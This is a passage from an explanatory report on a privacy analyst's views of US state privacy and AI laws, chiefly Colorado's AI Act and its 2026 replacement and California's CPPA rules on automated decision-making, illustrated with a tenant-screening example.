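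Lamont asked how lawmakers would approach AI and suggested that privacy law might be one of the more successful ways to govern it. Vermont's 2026 law fits this idea. It lets people question the result of profiling used in significant decisions, similar to a right he had noted in Minnesota's law, and requires companies to disclose whether they use personal information to train large language models.

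### Congress and partisanship

The last of the five questions was what the second Trump administration and a Republican Congress would mean for state privacy laws. Lamont saw a faint possibility of a federal law that would preempt them. In the Tech Policy Press discussion he joked that no one had ever gone broke betting against Congress on privacy. He had been more hopeful in 2021 and 2022, but he and Stauss wrote in 2024 that a federal law seemed "further away than ever".

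His doubts have held up so far. He had also suggested that business groups might seek a national law modelled on state laws like Texas's, and House Republicans introduced a similar bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It largely follows the framework used by most states with privacy laws and would replace those laws, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). The subcommittee split along party lines at the June hearing where Fitzgerald testified. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* pointed out that the bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, that the chance of a comprehensive law by year's end was "vanishingly small".

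Lamont also worried that privacy would become partisan in the states, where most laws had passed with large majorities from both parties. He thought new ideas such as Maryland's data minimization rule might divide legislators, and Democratic states might use privacy law to resist the administration on immigration or health care. He gave the example of Michigan, where Democrats hurried to protect reproductive health data after losing their House majority in November 2024 but did not succeed.

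LegiScan's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) lists 18 sponsors for the state's privacy bill, all Democrats, which was already some sign of a partisan divide. In 2026 Maryland amended the law in the way Lamont had described, restricting the sale of personal data for immigration enforcement.

He thought polarization could also reduce the number of new laws in 2025. None passed that year, but this does not show that partisanship was the cause. His former colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum suggested that it might have been chance, or that most of the states likely to pass a law already had. Oklahoma, Alabama and Louisiana later passed laws, which shows that Republican states were still willing to act. EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) criticizes the first two laws for failing to meaningfully protect consumers, so the parties may disagree more about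 how strict a privacy law should be than about whether to have one.

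## Analysis of AI and automated-decision rules

By the usual counts, states considered about 700 "AI bills" in 2024 and passed around a hundred. Lamont told Hendrix in the January 2025 Tech Policy Press interview that such numbers combine very different proposals. Some bills cover technology that companies have used for years, such as software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, known as automated decision-making technology. Others cover foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. He wanted people to look at which risk each bill addresses and how.

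Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, found that the states' most common approach was to regulate AI used in "consequential decisions", such as whether someone gets a job, a home or a loan. Legislators argued most about how much the software must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Industry feared that a law covering any software that "facilitates" a decision would include calculators and spreadsheets. Civil rights groups feared that if the software had to be the "controlling factor", a company could avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. They had some evidence for this from New York City, whose hiring law covers tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits, though some of those employers may not have used such tools at all.

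### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado's SB 205 of 2024, known as the Colorado AI Act, set a middle threshold. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped someone make the decision and could change the result. Lamont found it interesting that one of the first major state AI laws dealt with a particular use of AI, from the systems' training data to their effects on individuals.

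In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) explained what the law required of developers and of deployers, the companies that use the systems. Developers had to document a system's training data, its limitations and how they had tested it for bias. If they learned that it had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers needed a risk management programme and had to assess each system every year.

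Both also had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a characteristic such as race, sex or disability. The law would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the other requirements, though the state could rebut this.

Lamont and his colleagues thought this duty probably did not impose strict liability, so a discriminatory result alone would not prove a violation. They also thought the act covered neutral practices with unequal effects, although Governor Jared Polis, when he signed it, had urged legislators to focus on intentional discrimination. The act let deployers choose their own bias tests. This avoided writing a bad test into law, but advocates worried that companies would simply declare their own systems fair.

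### The lawmakers behind the act

Accounts differ on how much the multistate group of lawmakers that FPF convened influenced the act. FPF's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems* called the group one of several influences. Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* said the legislation originated in the group, which then had about 30 members. Brennen told Hendrix that the group had drafted the legislation.

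FPF's account is the most cautious, and FPF published it before the group became a liability. The lawmakers wrote in IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024) that they had been working together since 2022, a year before FPF says it convened the group. The Colorado bill closely followed a Connecticut bill by Maroney, who chaired the group's steering committee. This is good evidence that FPF brought the right people together, but doesn't show that FPF wrote any of the text.

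When free-market groups later blamed FPF for bills like Colorado's, Polonetsky called it a "neutral facilitator". The September 2024 report that Lamont co-wrote suggests a slightly more active role, saying FPF "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals", though that could still mean answering questions about drafts. None of these accounts names Lamont as an organizer of the group.

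### The task force and the repeal

Colorado set up a task force to recommend changes before the act took effect in February 2026. Lamont covered its 20 December 2024 meeting in *State Privacy & AI News* (2024), published in his newsletter, The Patchwork Dispatch. Two coalitions, one of public interest groups and one of technology associations, had proposed specific amendments. He picked out three disputes: the meaning of algorithmic discrimination, how much influence makes an AI system a substantial factor, and developers' duty of care. The coalitions also disagreed about consumer rights, notices and enforcement, which he did not write up in full. He thought anyone working on similar rules in Texas, Virginia, Connecticut or California would need to understand these disputes.

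The task force did not resolve them. Its February 2025 report recommended further discussions, according to Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that attempts to amend the act in 2025 failed. The act's start date was delayed to 30 June 2026.

Federal pressure increased in December 2025, when a presidential executive order criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. A federal lawsuit also challenged Colorado's act as unconstitutional. The lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement, but Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the stay was granted because the act was likely to be replaced, not because of the merits of the case.

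Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

SB 189 changed all three provisions Lamont had picked out. It abandons the concept of algorithmic discrimination, as Alston & Bird (2026) noted, and has no exemption for small businesses that deploy the technology. It replaces the "substantial factor" test with one that asks whether the technology "materially influences" a decision. It also drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

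Colorado's new law still entitles people to notice, an explanation of an adverse decision, a chance to correct the data behind it and an opportunity for human review. Its scope may cause trouble, however. In *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum was already asking the state to align the law's definition of automated decision-making technology with the one in its privacy act.

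### California's draft rules

Lamont expected one of the biggest technology policy developments of 2025 to come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which was writing rules on automated decisions under the state's privacy law. He told Hendrix that the proposed right to opt out seemed to go "a fair bit further" than many other states' privacy laws, and in some ways further than their AI laws.

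He didn't elaborate, but the draft supports him. Other states generally let people opt out of profiling that leads a company to provide or deny something important, such as a loan. California's draft extended this right to decisions that result in "access to" such things, the profiling of workers and students, and the use of personal information to train certain systems. Colorado's act mostly let people appeal a decision that had gone against them, while California's draft would have let them refuse the technology beforehand.

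### A tenant-screening tool under both

Suppose a landlord buys AI software that scores rental applicants using their credit and eviction records. A property manager looks at one applicant's score, reads her references and turns her down.

Colorado's 2024 act would have covered the landlord's use of the score, because the act applied to housing decisions and the score could have changed the result. The landlord would have had to tell the applicant about the software before or when using it on her, then give her the main reasons for the refusal, including how the score contributed and where the data came from. If the eviction record belonged to someone else, she could have corrected it and appealed, with a person reviewing the decision where feasible. A landlord with fewer than 50 employees who did not train the software on its own data could have skipped the risk programme and annual assessment,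 but not the notices or the appeal. The applicant could not have sued under the act, since only the attorney general could enforce it.

Under California's draft rules, a landlord covered by the state's privacy law would have had to notify the applicant before using the software and generally let her opt out, but only if the score was a "key factor" in the manager's decision. The draft gave the example of a score used as a "primary factor" but explained neither phrase. If the manager gave the references as much weight as the score, it would have been hard to know whether the applicant had the right to opt out.

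### FPF's comments and the final rules

In comments sent to the CPPA on 19 February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) first asked for a clearer explanation of "key factor". Francis and Lamont signed the comments, which are therefore fairly good evidence of Lamont's analysis, though they don't show who wrote which parts.

Francis and Lamont warned that too high a threshold would exempt dangerous uses, while too low a threshold might lead companies to avoid useful software, or to stop involving qualified people because the rules would apply anyway.

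The CPPA set a high threshold. Francis and Gluck (2025) explain in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* that the final rules apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The rules don't cover the property manager's decision if she understands the score, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. If the software automatically rejects applicants with low scores, the applicant can opt out. EPIC (2025) had warned that companies would have a strong incentive to describe their systems as just one input to a decision.

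In the Future of Privacy Forum (2023) comments to the CPPA, which the 2025 letter credits to him, Lamont named tenant screening as a higher-risk use and said a human "rubber stamp" should not remove the right to opt out. The final rules deal with rubber stamps fairly well, but their coverage is narrower than he wanted in at least one respect. He recommended covering automated steps that contribute substantially to a later decision, such as scoring résumés, and the final rules leave out many of these if a person properly makes the final decision.

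The 2025 comments also recommended that the CPPA remove or clarify the phrase "access to", and the CPPA removed it. The 16 other state privacy laws with a right to opt out of profiling did not use the phrase so broadly, and taken literally, it could cover trip-planning software or internet traffic management.

Three requests concerned training AI systems. The draft covered training any system "capable of" certain uses, including significant decisions about people. Francis and Lamont pointed out that a Magic 8 Ball is capable of deciding whom to hire, and suggested covering only intended or reasonably likely uses. They also asked what it meant for a system to "establish individual identity", and whether a company would have to retrain a model if someone opted out after training had begun. The last question is now mostly moot, because the final opt-out applies to businesses that use the technology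 to make significant decisions.

They were less successful with exemptions. They wanted California to consider exempting narrow procedural tasks, as Colorado had, along with anti-fraud tools, cybersecurity and some chatbots. The final rules exempt firewalls, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, but not anti-fraud tools, chatbots or cybersecurity generally. Even a spreadsheet loses its exemption if it replaces human decision-making.

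On risk assessments, they objected that a requirement to identify the "technology to be used" could include pencils, and preferred Colorado's practice of matching the level of detail to the risk. The draft also prohibited processing personal information when the privacy risks outweighed the benefits. They asked the CPPA to say that companies could count their safeguards in that comparison. A later draft removed the prohibition, a much larger concession than FPF had requested. EPIC complained about the removal in June 2025.

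Francis and Lamont also doubted that a board member was the right person to certify a cybersecurity audit, and proposed someone with authority over cybersecurity. The final rules assign the job to a qualified member of executive management. Francis and Lamont's last request was for more flexible privacy notices in virtual reality, since the draft rules could have made people leave the virtual environment to read a notice.

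FPF's influence on these changes is hard to judge. Some match its requests, but FPF was one of many asking for a narrower rule. EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* blamed an intense lobbying campaign and said each draft had conceded more to business. The California Privacy Protection Agency said it had removed references to AI to simplify implementation, and that the rules could still apply to AI.

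### Frontier models and synthetic content

Lamont said much less about the most powerful AI models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the developers of these models to have a written safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely. Lamont described it to Hendrix as "existential risk style regulation". He did not say how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was, or whether the veto was right.

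The bill's threshold was based on the computing power used to train a model. The report he wrote with Rice and Francis that September explained the dispute over this threshold without taking a side. Some experts thought more complex models could be more dangerous. Critics replied that computing power was a poor measure of risk and that such rules focused on speculative dangers instead of demonstrated ones, such as bias.

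He was more interested in whether other states would copy two California laws on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and other material. He described one kind of requirement to disclose a system's training data and another to mark the content itself, for example with a watermark. The descriptions fit AB 2013 and SB 942, which the September report had discussed while they awaited the governor's signature. By most counts, California passed 17 AI bills that year. Many were about election deepfakes, and Lamont noted that court challenges were delaying some of them.

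Lamont thought a Texas bill, HB 1709, might be the closest any state had come to a comprehensive AI law. It combined rules on automated decisions, a list of restricted uses like the one in the European Union's AI Act, and a programme for testing new systems. Brennen saw the bill as a test of whether the multistate group's approach could work in Republican states, and had already noticed opposition from the right.

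The bill would also have amended Texas's privacy law, and Lamont expected much of the actual regulation of AI development to come from states' existing privacy laws. Early evidence supports him, at least on automated decisions. California's rules, written under its privacy law, began to take effect on 1 January 2026, while Colorado repealed its separate AI act before it took effect.
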